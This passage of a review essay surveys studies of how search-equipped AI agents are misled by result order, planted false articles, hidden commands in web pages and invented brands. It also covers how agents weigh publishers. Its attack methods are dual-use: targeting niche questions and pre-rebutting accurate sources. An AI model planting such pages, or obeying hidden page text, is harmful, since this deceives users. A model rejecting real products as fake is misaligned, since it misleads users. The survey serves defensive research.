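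Their explanation is that retrieval systems that are good at finding useful passages also find misleading ones. When the system used embeddings, more than 60 per cent of queries had at least one strongly misleading passage in the top ten. These passages tend to rank near the top, alongside the useful ones, because they match the query for similar reasons. Moving the top results into a favoured position therefore gives both kinds more influence, and the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

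But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. If a new order corrects ten answers and makes ten others wrong, accuracy stays the same while 20 users get a different result. The study shows that rearranging ordinary search results can't improve accuracy much, but order could still do harm on a particular question, especially if someone has chosen what goes first. The models tested are also old now, and none ran its own searches.

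### From citing a page to believing it

An agent can cite a page without accepting its claims, so the effect of rank on belief has to be tested separately. For *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that argued for false conclusions and inserted them into the search results of deep research agents. They tested two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models (DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro). They counted a report against the agent only if the report endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

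Rank made almost no difference to how often the agents endorsed the false conclusion. They did so in 66.2 per cent of reports when the documents were at the front of the results, 65.5 per cent when they were spread out and 64.5 per cent when they were at the back. The rate varied by no more than 6 points for any combination of system and model. The SearchGEO experiment also found no significant effect of rank. The Synthetic Web experiment, which also tested agents with false information in their search results, did not vary rank, so it cannot show whether rank has an effect.

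The timing of a false document mattered much more than its position in the list. Agents endorsed its conclusion in 40.5 per cent of reports when they received it before starting their research, 44.2 per cent when they received it midway, and 85.5 per cent when they received it just before writing the report. A late document goes almost straight into the answer, without the further searches and several rounds of notes that could filter out an early one.

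Rank may have had little effect partly because few pages contradicted the false documents. Some of the documents' conclusions concerned methods, events or organisations that do not exist, and ordinary web pages rarely deny the existence of something nobody has heard of. If the results present only one side of a question, their order cannot favour one side over another. These agents also gather material over many searches, so their notes may not preserve the order of any one list.

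The order of results can matter more when an agent has to weigh many unfamiliar options. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rank products and services from a set of search snippets, then shuffled the snippets and asked again. Items moved an average of 2.30 places for popular subjects, such as family SUVs, and 4.15 places for niche subjects, such as family law firms in Toronto. The model probably learned strong preferences among cars in training but had to rely on the snippets for law firms.

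The size of these shifts is hard to interpret. Randomly reordering ten items would move each by 3.3 places on average, so a figure of 4.15 suggests that the lists were longer or that some items dropped out. But when Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only the snippets and ignore its prior knowledge, the average shift for niche subjects fell from 4.15 places to 0.46. Much of the instability therefore came from how the model combined the snippets with its own vague knowledge.

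### Which pages the agent opens

So far, rank has meant the order of texts the model has already received. Rank can also influence which pages an agent opens, and an unopened page can contribute only its title and snippet. The replay experiment could not detect this effect because it gave the agent text from all five pages. People tend to click the top results.

Agents may not favour the top result. *EcoGEO* tested a GPT-5.1 agent by inserting a target page at different ranks. On one set of tasks, the agent opened that page first 31.2 per cent of the time at rank 1, 42.2 per cent at rank 5 and 37.5 per cent at rank 10. On a set of shopping tasks, the figures were 49.6, 61.2 and 59.5 per cent. The agent also recommended the target least often when it was at rank 1. These results come from one model and from pages designed to win recommendations, so they do not show that a top rank makes agents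 less likely to choose a page. They are, however, evidence against the idea that an agent simply opens results in order.

Other evidence also suggests that models depend less on position than people do. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people and language models chose from randomly ordered lists. Position bias was low for most of the models and higher for the people. According to the paper, however, a small bias could grow if agents follow one another's early recommendations.

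*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, November 2026) is the most direct test of whether a result's position affects both what an agent opens and what it believes. Xiao and Yu invented small collections of documents about fictional people and events so that models could not answer from memory. One question asked who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results always held the same three documents, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant. Only the order of the two documents that supported an answer changed. The agent saw titles and nine-word snippets, and could make three calls in total to search or open a document.

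In a comparison condition, the models had no search tool and received the full text of all five relevant documents at once. Three supported the right answer and two the wrong one. The table shows how much the share of wrong answers changed when a document supporting the wrong answer came first, and what the searching agents did in trials with that order.

| Model | Change when searching (points) | Change with all text supplied (points) | Opened the right document | Gave the wrong answer after opening it |
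|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | +0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 0.0 | 95% | 16% |
| Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 | 83% | 34% |
| Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 | 29% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | +9.6 | 0.0 | 66% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | −1.0 | 99% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 | 97% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 | 80% | 22% |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 | 96% | 4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 | 91% | 66% |

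When the agents searched, the order of results clearly affected nine of the ten models. The exception is Fable 5, which returned so many empty responses that even the direction of its effect is uncertain. The largest effect was on MiniMax M2.5, whose wrong answers rose from about 3 per cent to about 69 per cent when the wrong document moved from second place to first. When the models were instead given all the text, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect.

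When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 trials, but it did in 43 per cent of the other 142. Opus 5 may have been more careful in the trials where it read further, so the comparison does not prove that opening the right document would have prevented the mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always opened the right document and still gave the wrong answer in 69 per cent of those trials, so rank affected more than which documents it read.

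The comparison between searching and full text is imperfect because the evidence differed as well as the method. A model given all five documents had a three-to-two majority for the right answer, while an agent that looked only at the first page saw one document on each side. Some of the near-zero effects also came from models that declined to choose an answer, as GLM-5 did in roughly two thirds of trials when given the full text.

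When an agent must choose between two otherwise equal documents, even a slight preference for the higher-ranked one can produce a large swing in its answers. If the top document is only slightly more likely to be right, say 52 per cent against 48, the agent does best to pick it every time. The large effects in such cases therefore show that rank broke the tie, but not that the agent considered it strong evidence.

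Instead of choosing, the agents could have reported that the sources disagreed, as GLM-5 did in most of its searches, or used a remaining call to look for another document. Opus 5 declined to choose in only 3 per cent of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 8 per cent. Their users would usually have received a definite name, and whether it was right depended heavily on which of two short documents the search tool had listed first.

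## Whether agents trust a page because it was retrieved

An agent that ignores the order of its results might still trust a page because the search returned it. Zhu and colleagues planted false documents that persuaded deep research agents almost as often from the bottom of the list as from the top, which hints at this kind of trust.

### Why presence might carry weight

One likely cause is the prompt. Developers often tell a model to answer only from the documents it receives, which discourages invention but makes it harder for the model to flag a document as wrong. In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested the opposite instruction by adding a paragraph to the user's question that told the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable evidence supported it. In the DeerFlow system, this cut the share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion from 60–76 per cent to 37–57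 per cent, depending on the model. The prompt clearly matters, but many reports still endorsed the false conclusion with the warning in place.

Training is another possible cause. If developers reward answers that stick to the supplied text, and that text is nearly always correct in training, a model may learn to treat supplied text as correct. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) suggests that models form a habit of reading the top result and then answering. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) suggests that models may handle unreliable evidence badly because their training seldom includes it. Neither paper tests its suggestion. A test would need to compare two copies of one model, only one of them trained on documents that are sometimes false.

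It may also matter that the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question, a Mayo Clinic page and a blog as a single stream of text. Only more text, such as a web address, shows where each source begins, so the model could easily lose track of which source made a claim.

A result from June 2026 suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. For the SearchGEO experiment in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) hid text in web pages where a human reader would not see it. When the hidden text ordered the agent to recommend a product, Gemini 3 Flash did so in 1 of 44 cases (2.3 per cent). When the text instead made factual-sounding claims for the product, the model recommended it in 8 of 44 (18.2 per cent). The model could apparently recognise an order that didn't come from its user, even in a mixed stream, but claims influenced it more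 often.

### One false article among thousands

*Synthetic Web*, published in March 2026, tested whether a single false article could mislead an agent that had plenty of accurate ones available. Shah and Ozgur used GPT-5 to write 15,476 linked articles on 77 websites, set in four invented worlds. The laws, companies and studies in them were fictional, so that agents would have to rely on what they retrieved. The researchers also put each question to GPT-5 four times without search and dropped any that it answered correctly at least twice, which left 587 questions.

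Agents could use their tools for up to 100 rounds per question. Each search returned ten titles with snippets and domains, and agents could open the full articles with a second tool. The prompt included instructions to "be skeptical" and to compare sources. In half of the runs, the first search also returned a false article written for the question's topic. This article was always in first place, and the accurate articles remained available.

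One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law for using an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a review that didn't exist, and said the lower figure came from an earlier draft of the law. GPT-4o read it, stopped searching, and answered $8.7 million with 90 per cent confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the false figure.

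Each model answered every question ten times with the false article and ten times without it. The last column gives the net loss as a share of the model's original correct answers.

| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |
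| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% | – |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

The two smallest models could hardly do the task, so their results are uninformative. With the false article present, the other four lost most of their correct answers and rarely searched further to resolve the conflict. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without the article and 6.61 with it. The models' stated confidence also stayed high as their accuracy collapsed. More searching might not have helped much, since GPT-5 once made 162 calls to build a timeline and still put the events in the wrong order.

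People who used the same search tool answered 98 per cent of questions correctly without the false article and 93 per cent with it. Shah and Ozgur present this as a check that the questions were answerable, and it is too limited to show much more, partly because it covered only 50 questions from one world. The same person also seems to have answered each question under both conditions, in varying order, so some participants would have found the right answer before they saw the false article. The 93 per cent must be some kind of average, because no whole number of correct answers out of 50 gives that figure.

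Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that agents anchor on the top result, treating its rank as a measure of how strong the evidence is. Their experiment can't test this because the false article always came first. Adding that article introduced a falsehood, put it in the most prominent position, and targeted it closely at the accurate information. The article on penalties gave reasons to reject the accurate articles, which contained no rebuttal, so it might have persuaded an agent even from tenth place.

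The benchmark therefore shows that one prominent false page is enough to mislead these models, but not that its rank is the cause. The researchers say that placing the page first gives a "controlled lower bound" on vulnerability. But if rank matters, a false page should mislead models most when it ranks first, so the result is closer to an upper bound for a single page.

Moving the article within the results would separate the effect of its rank from the effect of its presence, but to show whether agents trust a page *because* a search returned it, a study would have to deliver the same text by another route. The nearest evidence is a by-product of the study by Zhu and colleagues, who could not plant documents in the search results of Google's Gemini Deep Research and so supplied them as local files. Given three such documents, Gemini endorsed the false conclusion in 54 per cent of reports.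 The open-source agents, which retrieved theirs through search, averaged 61 per cent. These are different systems, and an agent may have good reason to trust a file from its user, but the comparison gives little sign that false text has to be retrieved through search to be persuasive.

### Tests on newer models

*Synthetic Web* tested models from 2024 and 2025. Two later experiments tested newer models by planting pages that promoted particular products or services among real web pages. Their task and measure of failure differ from those in *Synthetic Web*, so they are not replications.

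Retrieving a page does not always make a model accept its claims. SearchGEO tested 13 models in June 2026 on questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. In one condition, a planted page made to look like an institution's replaced the first of ten Google results. On average, the models endorsed its claim in 14.2 per cent of cases. The rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to 27.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Across the whole experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack in all 264 cases, including those with several planted pages.

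These rates are far lower than the losses in *Synthetic Web*, probably in part because the questions concerned the real world. A model that already knows some reputable products has a reason to doubt an unknown one, whereas an agent in an invented world has only the articles. The two most resistant models, Claude and GPT-5.4-mini, seemed to resist the planted pages in different ways. Claude often flagged them as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.36 searches per case, and Chen, Ren and colleagues think it relied on its memory.

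Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) got worse results from ten models in September 2026, in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They added 770 pages promoting invented brands to a collection of about 72,000 real pages, then asked the agents for product recommendations. Even when the planted pages gave no evidence for their claims, agents that saw an invented brand endorsed it in 26.6 to 59.7 per cent of runs. The rate was 29.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 33.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the scoring was strict, because even calling a brand "worth considering" counted as an endorsement.

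A prompt instructing models to doubt the documents helped some much more than others. On the same bare claims, it cut the rate from 37.5 to 10.9 per cent for Kimi K3 and from 29.7 to 17.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate stayed at 33.3 per cent.

The agents also seldom checked a brand independently. By default, they did so in about 2 per cent of the runs in which they saw one, and the cautionary prompt raised this to 17 per cent. This measure probably misses some attempts, because the agent had to search for independent evidence about the brand and then open a new page that the researchers hadn't planted. An agent that looked for reviews of an invented brand and found only planted ones would not have counted.

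How readily a model defers to a page depends partly on how much work it does between reading the page and answering. Bi and colleagues found that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B endorsed fewer invented brands when they could search, choose pages and search again than when they received the top pages all at once and had to answer. Explicit reasoning before the answer also helped. It lowered the endorsement rate from 47.8 to 38.1 per cent for Kimi K3 and from 50.3 to 34.2 per cent for Qwen, averaged over the different kinds of planted page.

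### How relevance can count twice

Models sometimes accept a document that they would reject if asked to check it. Zhu and colleagues used only false documents that five models with search tools had all judged misleading. Three of those models then powered the research agents. None of the agents reached the false conclusion without a false document, but with one, they endorsed that conclusion in 54.7 per cent of reports on average.

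The researchers kept only documents that all five models had rejected, so this doesn't show that models usually recognise falsehoods. They had also made the documents look like papers from prestigious institutions. But the models could reject these particular documents, and the agents often failed to do so during a long research task.

An older experiment suggests what models rely on when nobody asks them to judge a source. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web passages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model two passages, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which side it took. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it, counting both orders of presentation. They tested GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models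 based on Llama or Llama 2.

For every model except GPT-4, passages more similar to the question won more often. When the researchers added an opening line saying that the text was about the question, the win rate rose substantially, even though the line contained no new evidence. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or even lowered the win rate, although both tend to make people trust a text.

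Search systems select pages mostly for relevance, so a model that also treats relevance as a reason to believe a page counts the same property twice. A blog post titled "Does water with meals dilute gastric juices?" would be more likely to be both retrieved and believed when a user asks that question, because its title matches.

The experiment probably overstates the problem for current agents. The prompt told the models to use only the supplied text, and the passages came without web addresses, so a model couldn't tell a medical journal from a sweetener company unless the text revealed the source. The models are also several generations old. But one finding fits the newer work, where a model's judgement of a text was also a poor guide to how it used the text. When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing a passage was on its own, the ratings had little to do with which passages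 the models' answers followed.

### Retrieved text against memory

Agents are often right to defer to retrieved text, because they search partly to correct outdated memories. An agent that dismissed every page that contradicted its memory would gain little from searching.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and memory supports one while a retrieved page supports the other. Let *m* be the chance that the memory is right, before the agent reads the page, and *r* the share of such pages that are right. If their errors are independent, then

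odds that the page is right = (1 − m)/m × r/(1 − r)

When a page contradicts the model's memory, the agent should believe the page only if it is more likely to be right than the memory is. Suppose pages of a certain kind are right 80 per cent of the time. If one contradicts a settled fact about digestion that the model has a 95 per cent chance of remembering correctly, the page has only a 17 per cent chance of being right. If it contradicts the model's memory of who runs a certain company, and that memory is old enough to have only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the page's chance is 86 per cent. An agent that defers to the page equally in both cases will get many settled facts wrong.

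Wan and colleagues summarise early studies, including Longpre and colleagues (2021) and Xie and colleagues (2023), as showing that models are "largely receptive" to retrieved text that conflicts with what they learned in training. Those studies mostly used simple factual questions and trusted passages, where deferring to the text does the least harm.

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested models in a much harsher setting in *Worse than Zero-shot?*. Their RAGuard benchmark has 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates, with verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and a collection of Reddit posts to search. All eight models tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, judged the claims less accurately with one retrieved post than with none. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 4.8 percentage points, even though the prompts warned that the posts might be wrong.

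The formula suggests why. About 60 per cent of the posts that led GPT-4 to a verdict led it to the right one. Seven of the eight models were already right more often than that from memory, so they would usually have done better to ignore a post that disagreed with them. This calculation is rough because the averages cover different sets of claims, but it suggests that the models gave Reddit posts too much weight. It is little evidence about searches that return better sources.

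RAGuard's most dramatic figures should be read with more caution. With only misleading posts to read, every model's accuracy fell below 50 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped from 74.5 to 36.0 per cent. But a post counted as misleading only if it had already made GPT-4 give the wrong verdict, so the test used posts already known to mislead a language model. People coped better with the posts than the models did, but that comparison used only 64 examples and four participants.

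A model that adopts a false page's answer should at least report lower confidence. Kim and colleagues tested this by comparing the confidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated with and without different kinds of evidence. True evidence made the models more confident, as it should. On school science questions, it raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 85 to 94 per cent and its accuracy from 67 to 84 per cent.

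False evidence lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy to 57 per cent but left its confidence almost unchanged, at 83 per cent. On mathematical word problems, false solution steps raised its confidence from 74 to 93 per cent while its accuracy fell from 7.8 to 2.3 per cent. Only GPT-4o became significantly less confident.

GPT-3.5 may have accepted the false evidence even though its confidence held steady. The researchers measured its confidence in whatever answer it gave, so it could have switched to the false answer and been just as sure of it as of the old one. Either way, a user couldn't have told from its stated confidence that something had gone wrong, which was also true in *Synthetic Web*.

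The case for deferring to a retrieved page is weakest when the agent has the least knowledge to check it against. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) tested 12 models as product recommenders and found that a single false page at the top of the results could mislead a model, especially one with no stable knowledge of the products. *Beyond Belief* (2026) cites a related finding by Guo and colleagues (2025) that models are more easily misled about events after their training ended. That study put the false claims in the user's question rather than in search results, but the same difficulty applies to search, because new events are the main reason to search and a model can't check claims about them against its memory.

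In these cases, the average reliability of web pages is a poor value for *r*. Someone who wants to mislead an agent can choose a question that few reliable pages address, as people have done with invented products on the live web. If most of the pages that answer it come from that person, *r* for that question may be close to zero, even if most web pages are accurate. The formula can't be used to detect when the average no longer applies, so the agent would need some evidence about the source.

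Agents that refuse to defer to retrieved pages can also be wrong. In a side test, Chen, Ren and colleagues asked models for add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. When three planted pages promoted an invented skill, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten cases and gave the command to install it. The model had been resistant in the main experiment but was not here, perhaps because it had no prior knowledge of such products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to recommend the skill in all ten cases. But when the results contained no planted pages, Claude still rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases, although both were real.

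## How agents respond to information about who published a page

When an agent cannot check a page's claim against its own knowledge, the page's publisher is the obvious thing to consider. Search results usually include a web address, so the agent often has this information. Several experiments from 2026 test whether language models use it, mostly by showing them the same content under different publishers' names.

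### Invented sources and invented facts

A model's response to a real newspaper depends on both how it treats newspapers in general and what it has learned about that one. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this in *Whose Facts Win?* by inventing both the sources and the facts. They started with 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities, each described in a table, and changed one detail at a time to make equally plausible rival versions, which gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. The invented sources were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505.

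They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model read a pair of tables and had to choose between two answers, A and B, first without any sources and then with a source attached to each table. The effect of the sources is

source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources),

where P(A) is the probability the model gives to answer A, as a share of what it gives to A and B together. Suppose that without sources a model gives 44 per cent to A, 36 per cent to B and the rest to other words. P(A) is then 0.44/0.80, or 0.55. If attributing A to a civil registry and B to a social media account raises P(A) to 0.70, the source preference is 0.15 in favour of the registry. The subtraction removes any liking for A that has nothing to do with the source, such as a habit of choosing the first option. The researchers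 averaged the result over all the pairs, in both orders.

All 13 models preferred a claim with any kind of source to one marked as having none. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 placed both government agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. Every model also leaned towards newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

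This order is a reasonable default. A civil registry is more likely than an anonymous account to know when someone was born. But no order suits every claim, and Schuster and colleagues do not assume one does. They mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. Favouring accounts with more followers is harder to defend, since a follower count is little evidence of whether an account knows a stranger's nationality. The facts in Schuster and colleagues' experiment were invented, so neither answer was correct. The experiment can therefore show which sources models favour, but not whether favouring them makes answers more accurate.

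When the tables had no sources, the right response was that the question had no answer. In a further test, the researchers offered this as a third option, but most models rarely chose it. With sources attached, seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4 per cent, and only Qwen2.5 14B gave it more than half. Adding sources made little difference for most models, and the larger changes were in both directions. The average probability fell from 59 to 46 per cent for Qwen2.5 32B but rose from 46 to 56 per cent for the 14B version.

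A model's answers about which sources are credible do not reliably predict which sources it favours in practice. The researchers also asked each model which of two sources was more credible, without giving it any facts to choose between. They compared the answers with the models' behaviour in 195 cases (15 kinds of contrast for each of 13 models). In 139 cases the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but stronger, and in 38 the two were significantly opposed. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured younger people as sources when resolving conflicts, but older people when asked.

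These models did not search or reason step by step, and most date from 2024. Repeating a claim from a low-ranked source could overturn their preferences.

### Named outlets and shops

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4, pairs of news stories, research papers or product descriptions that meant the same thing but were attributed to different real publishers. The models had to pick the better one, for instance the story with higher journalistic standards. Larger models strongly preferred some publishers over others and largely agreed on which ones, while smaller models had weaker preferences.

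Some of these choices depended on the subject, as Wilson's idea of cognitive authority requires. Models picked a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time when it was about health, but 19 per cent when it was about computer vision. They picked the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97 per cent of comparisons for electronics and 51 per cent for groceries.

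Other choices made less sense. Models treated a source differently depending on whether its description gave its age or the equivalent founding year. Some preferred news sources with fewer followers and others preferred those with more, whereas all the models tested by Schuster and colleagues tended to prefer those with more. The tasks may explain the difference, since one concerned journalistic standards and the other a fact. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80 per cent of the time under its full name but only 53 per cent under its X handle, @apfactcheck. A model that fails to recognise a publisher's genuine handle may also fail to notice a false one.

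Khan and colleagues ran a more realistic test with 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that presents an article from the left, the centre and the right on each event. Each model had to choose one of the three articles. Showing the outlets' names changed the choices substantially, and so did swapping the names between articles. The larger models mostly favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they would choose a right-leaning article if it carried one of those outlets' names. An instruction not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

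An outlet's name is evidence about a story, so models have good reason to consider it. If the models made a mistake, it was giving the name more weight than the article itself. The AllSides test can't show whether they made this mistake, because it doesn't measure which article was best.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 agents, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on a total of 4,822 requests for products, places to stay or research papers. The agents searched the live web and received up to ten results at a time. Another model, which could not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results from different websites that met the same requirements. They ran each list in every possible rotation, so that each result appeared once in every position.

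Every agent preferred some websites and avoided others, even among sites of the same kind. Ten of the 12 preferred Booking.com, for example, while half avoided Expedia. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, agents typically chose the worse item 68 per cent of the time. They chose it 2 per cent of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19 per cent when both items came from neutral sites.

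The gap between 68 and 2 per cent probably overstates the influence of the names. The researchers identified preferred sites from the same runs, and those sites' items may have had merits that a list of requirements didn't cover. To isolate the effect of the names, they took pairs of equally suitable items, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site, and swapped the names and addresses while leaving the descriptions unchanged. GPT-5.6 Luna was more likely to choose an item under the preferred site's name, by 27 percentage points for shopping, 20 for accommodation and 14 for research papers. The difference was positive for all 12 models in all three areas, and significant at the 1 per cent level in 33 of the 36 cases.

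The agents responded mostly to a page's web address. When the researchers hid all signs of the source and then restored them in steps, the address alone accounted for over 80 per cent of the effect in nine of the 11 models compared.

### Asking models to rate websites

To use web addresses well, a model must know which ones deserve trust. In March 2026, Yao and colleagues tested this knowledge with a benchmark in three parts. Models judge the authority of 10,000 web domains in the first part and of 22,000 basketball players, films and songs in the second. The third part has 120 yes/no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, each with ten web pages of mixed quality. The team tested five small models, two from the Llama 3 family and three from the Qwen3 family with reasoning mode switched off.

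The researchers treated a website's PageRank, on Google's old public scale of 0 to 10, as its true level of authority, leaving out the very few sites that scored 10. They compared each model's scores with PageRank using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Given only the domain name, Qwen3-32B reached a correlation of 0.75 when it scored two sites at a time and 0.74 when it scored ten. The Llama models reached about 0.66 on lists of ten.

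Adding text from the sites made most of these judgements worse. On lists of ten, Qwen3-32B's correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.63 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.67 to 0.29. Yao and colleagues suggest that several long texts at once draw the model's attention to surface features such as style, which have little to do with authority. Consistent with this, they also found that text made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B when it scored sites one at a time.

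The researchers' measure of authority may also be responsible. PageRank is based on links, not on a page's content, so a model that lowers a famous site's score after reading a badly argued page on it will agree less with PageRank, even if its judgement has improved. Something like this happened with social media sites, which Llama 3.1 8B rated 1.5 points above their PageRank on average from domain names alone, but 0.2 points below it when given text. The researchers regard the higher ratings as a mistake caused by brand recognition, so in this case they favour the ratings made with text.

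Text also helped when two sites had similar PageRanks. Qwen3-32B picked the higher-ranked site in 37 per cent of such pairs when it saw only the names, and in 73 per cent when it also saw text. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so the names must have led the model towards the site with the lower PageRank. That could be a fault in the model or in PageRank.

PageRank is a poor measure of authority for some of these sites. In the benchmark, the average government site scores 5.7 and the average social media site 6.0, so a model loses marks if it rates government sites well above social media, as seems sensible. The education department of Xinjiang, a region of China, has a PageRank of 2, so Qwen3-32B's score of 9 counts as an error of seven points. Spotify scores 0, which is hard to believe for a site with so many incoming links. Yao and colleagues discuss several of these cases and accept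 that PageRank misses the authority of official sites with few incoming links.

The second part of the benchmark has a deeper problem because it treats fame as authority. It measures the "authority" of a player, film or song by the number of languages in which Wikipedia has an article about it, and the prompt defines authority as public recognition or fame. Models did well at this, with correlations of up to 0.90 for films. But authority in Wilson's sense requires knowledge of a subject, which a song can't have, so the models were recognising fame. This part of the benchmark partly rewards the confusion that makes agents trust popular pages.

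The third part avoids this problem by checking whether the final answers are correct. The model scored the ten pages for each question by relevance, usefulness or authority, then answered from the highest-scoring pages. When scoring for authority, it saw only the pages' addresses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model kept only one page.

| Model | All ten pages | Most relevant page | Most useful page | Most authoritative page |
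|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8 | 37.5 | 49.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 63.3 |

Choosing pages by authority raised every model's score by 6 to 18 points. Choosing them by relevance made four of the five models do worse than they did with all ten pages. With 120 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so the smallest gain could be chance, but it is encouraging that every model improved. The test favours authority, because the researchers deliberately mixed pages with high and low PageRanks and chose subjects on which low-authority sites often give plausible wrong answers.

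The models were given the pages' addresses in both conditions. When they answered from all ten pages, with each page's address listed above its text, they did little better than chance. The same models could pick out the better publishers when asked to do only that, so they had the ability to improve their answers but made poor use of it while answering. The instruction to rely solely on the documents may have made them less likely to dismiss any.

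### The sources that deployed assistants cite

Commercial assistants use larger models and may filter search results before passing them to the model. Outsiders can't easily separate the effects of model size and filtering, but they can check the quality of the sources an assistant cites.

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four assistants in the second half of 2025 on 100 claims that fact-checkers had already debunked. The researchers phrased each claim in six ways, half as a fact-checker would and half as someone who believed the claim would. They rated the cited sites mainly by Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news outlets for accuracy, and left out sites without a rating.

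| Assistant | Credible sources (%) | Non-credible sources (%) | Conversations citing disinformation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 2.3 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 71.4 | 2.0 | 15 |
| Perplexity | 86.3 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0 | 1.1 | 4 |

Few of the cited sources were non-credible, but an assistant that cites more sources is more likely to include at least one that is. GPT-5 averaged 20 sources per conversation and Perplexity six, which helps to explain the last column. The user's wording mattered a little. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources was 1.8 per cent when the user wrote as a fact-checker and 2.7 per cent when the user wrote as a believer.

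GPT-5 switched to its slower "thinking" mode in 58 of its 600 conversations. In those, 85.8 per cent of its rated sources were credible, compared with 69.8 per cent in the rest. Reasoning may help the model choose sources, but the model may also have switched to this mode for questions that had better sources available.

All four assistants probably did better on these claims than they would on most everyday questions. Every claim already had a published fact-check, which few everyday questions have, and fact-checking sites supplied between 16 and 35 per cent of the citations.

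In a larger audit, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries through six AI search products, Google and Bing. On a credibility scale from −10 to 10, also based on Media Bias/Fact Check, Bing averaged 4.4 and Google 2.5. The AI products ranged from 2.2 for Gemini to 3.2 for Google's AI Mode, so they were not clearly better than ordinary search.

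These averages are less informative than they look because a single site can make up much of a system's rated links. Wikipedia, which scores −0.9 on this scale, made up about a third of all rated citations and 41 per cent of Gemini's. Gemini may therefore rank last mainly because it cites Wikipedia a lot, which many people would not consider a serious failing. Bing's lead comes partly from links to bing.com, which scores 6.3 and made up 28 per cent of Bing's rated results.

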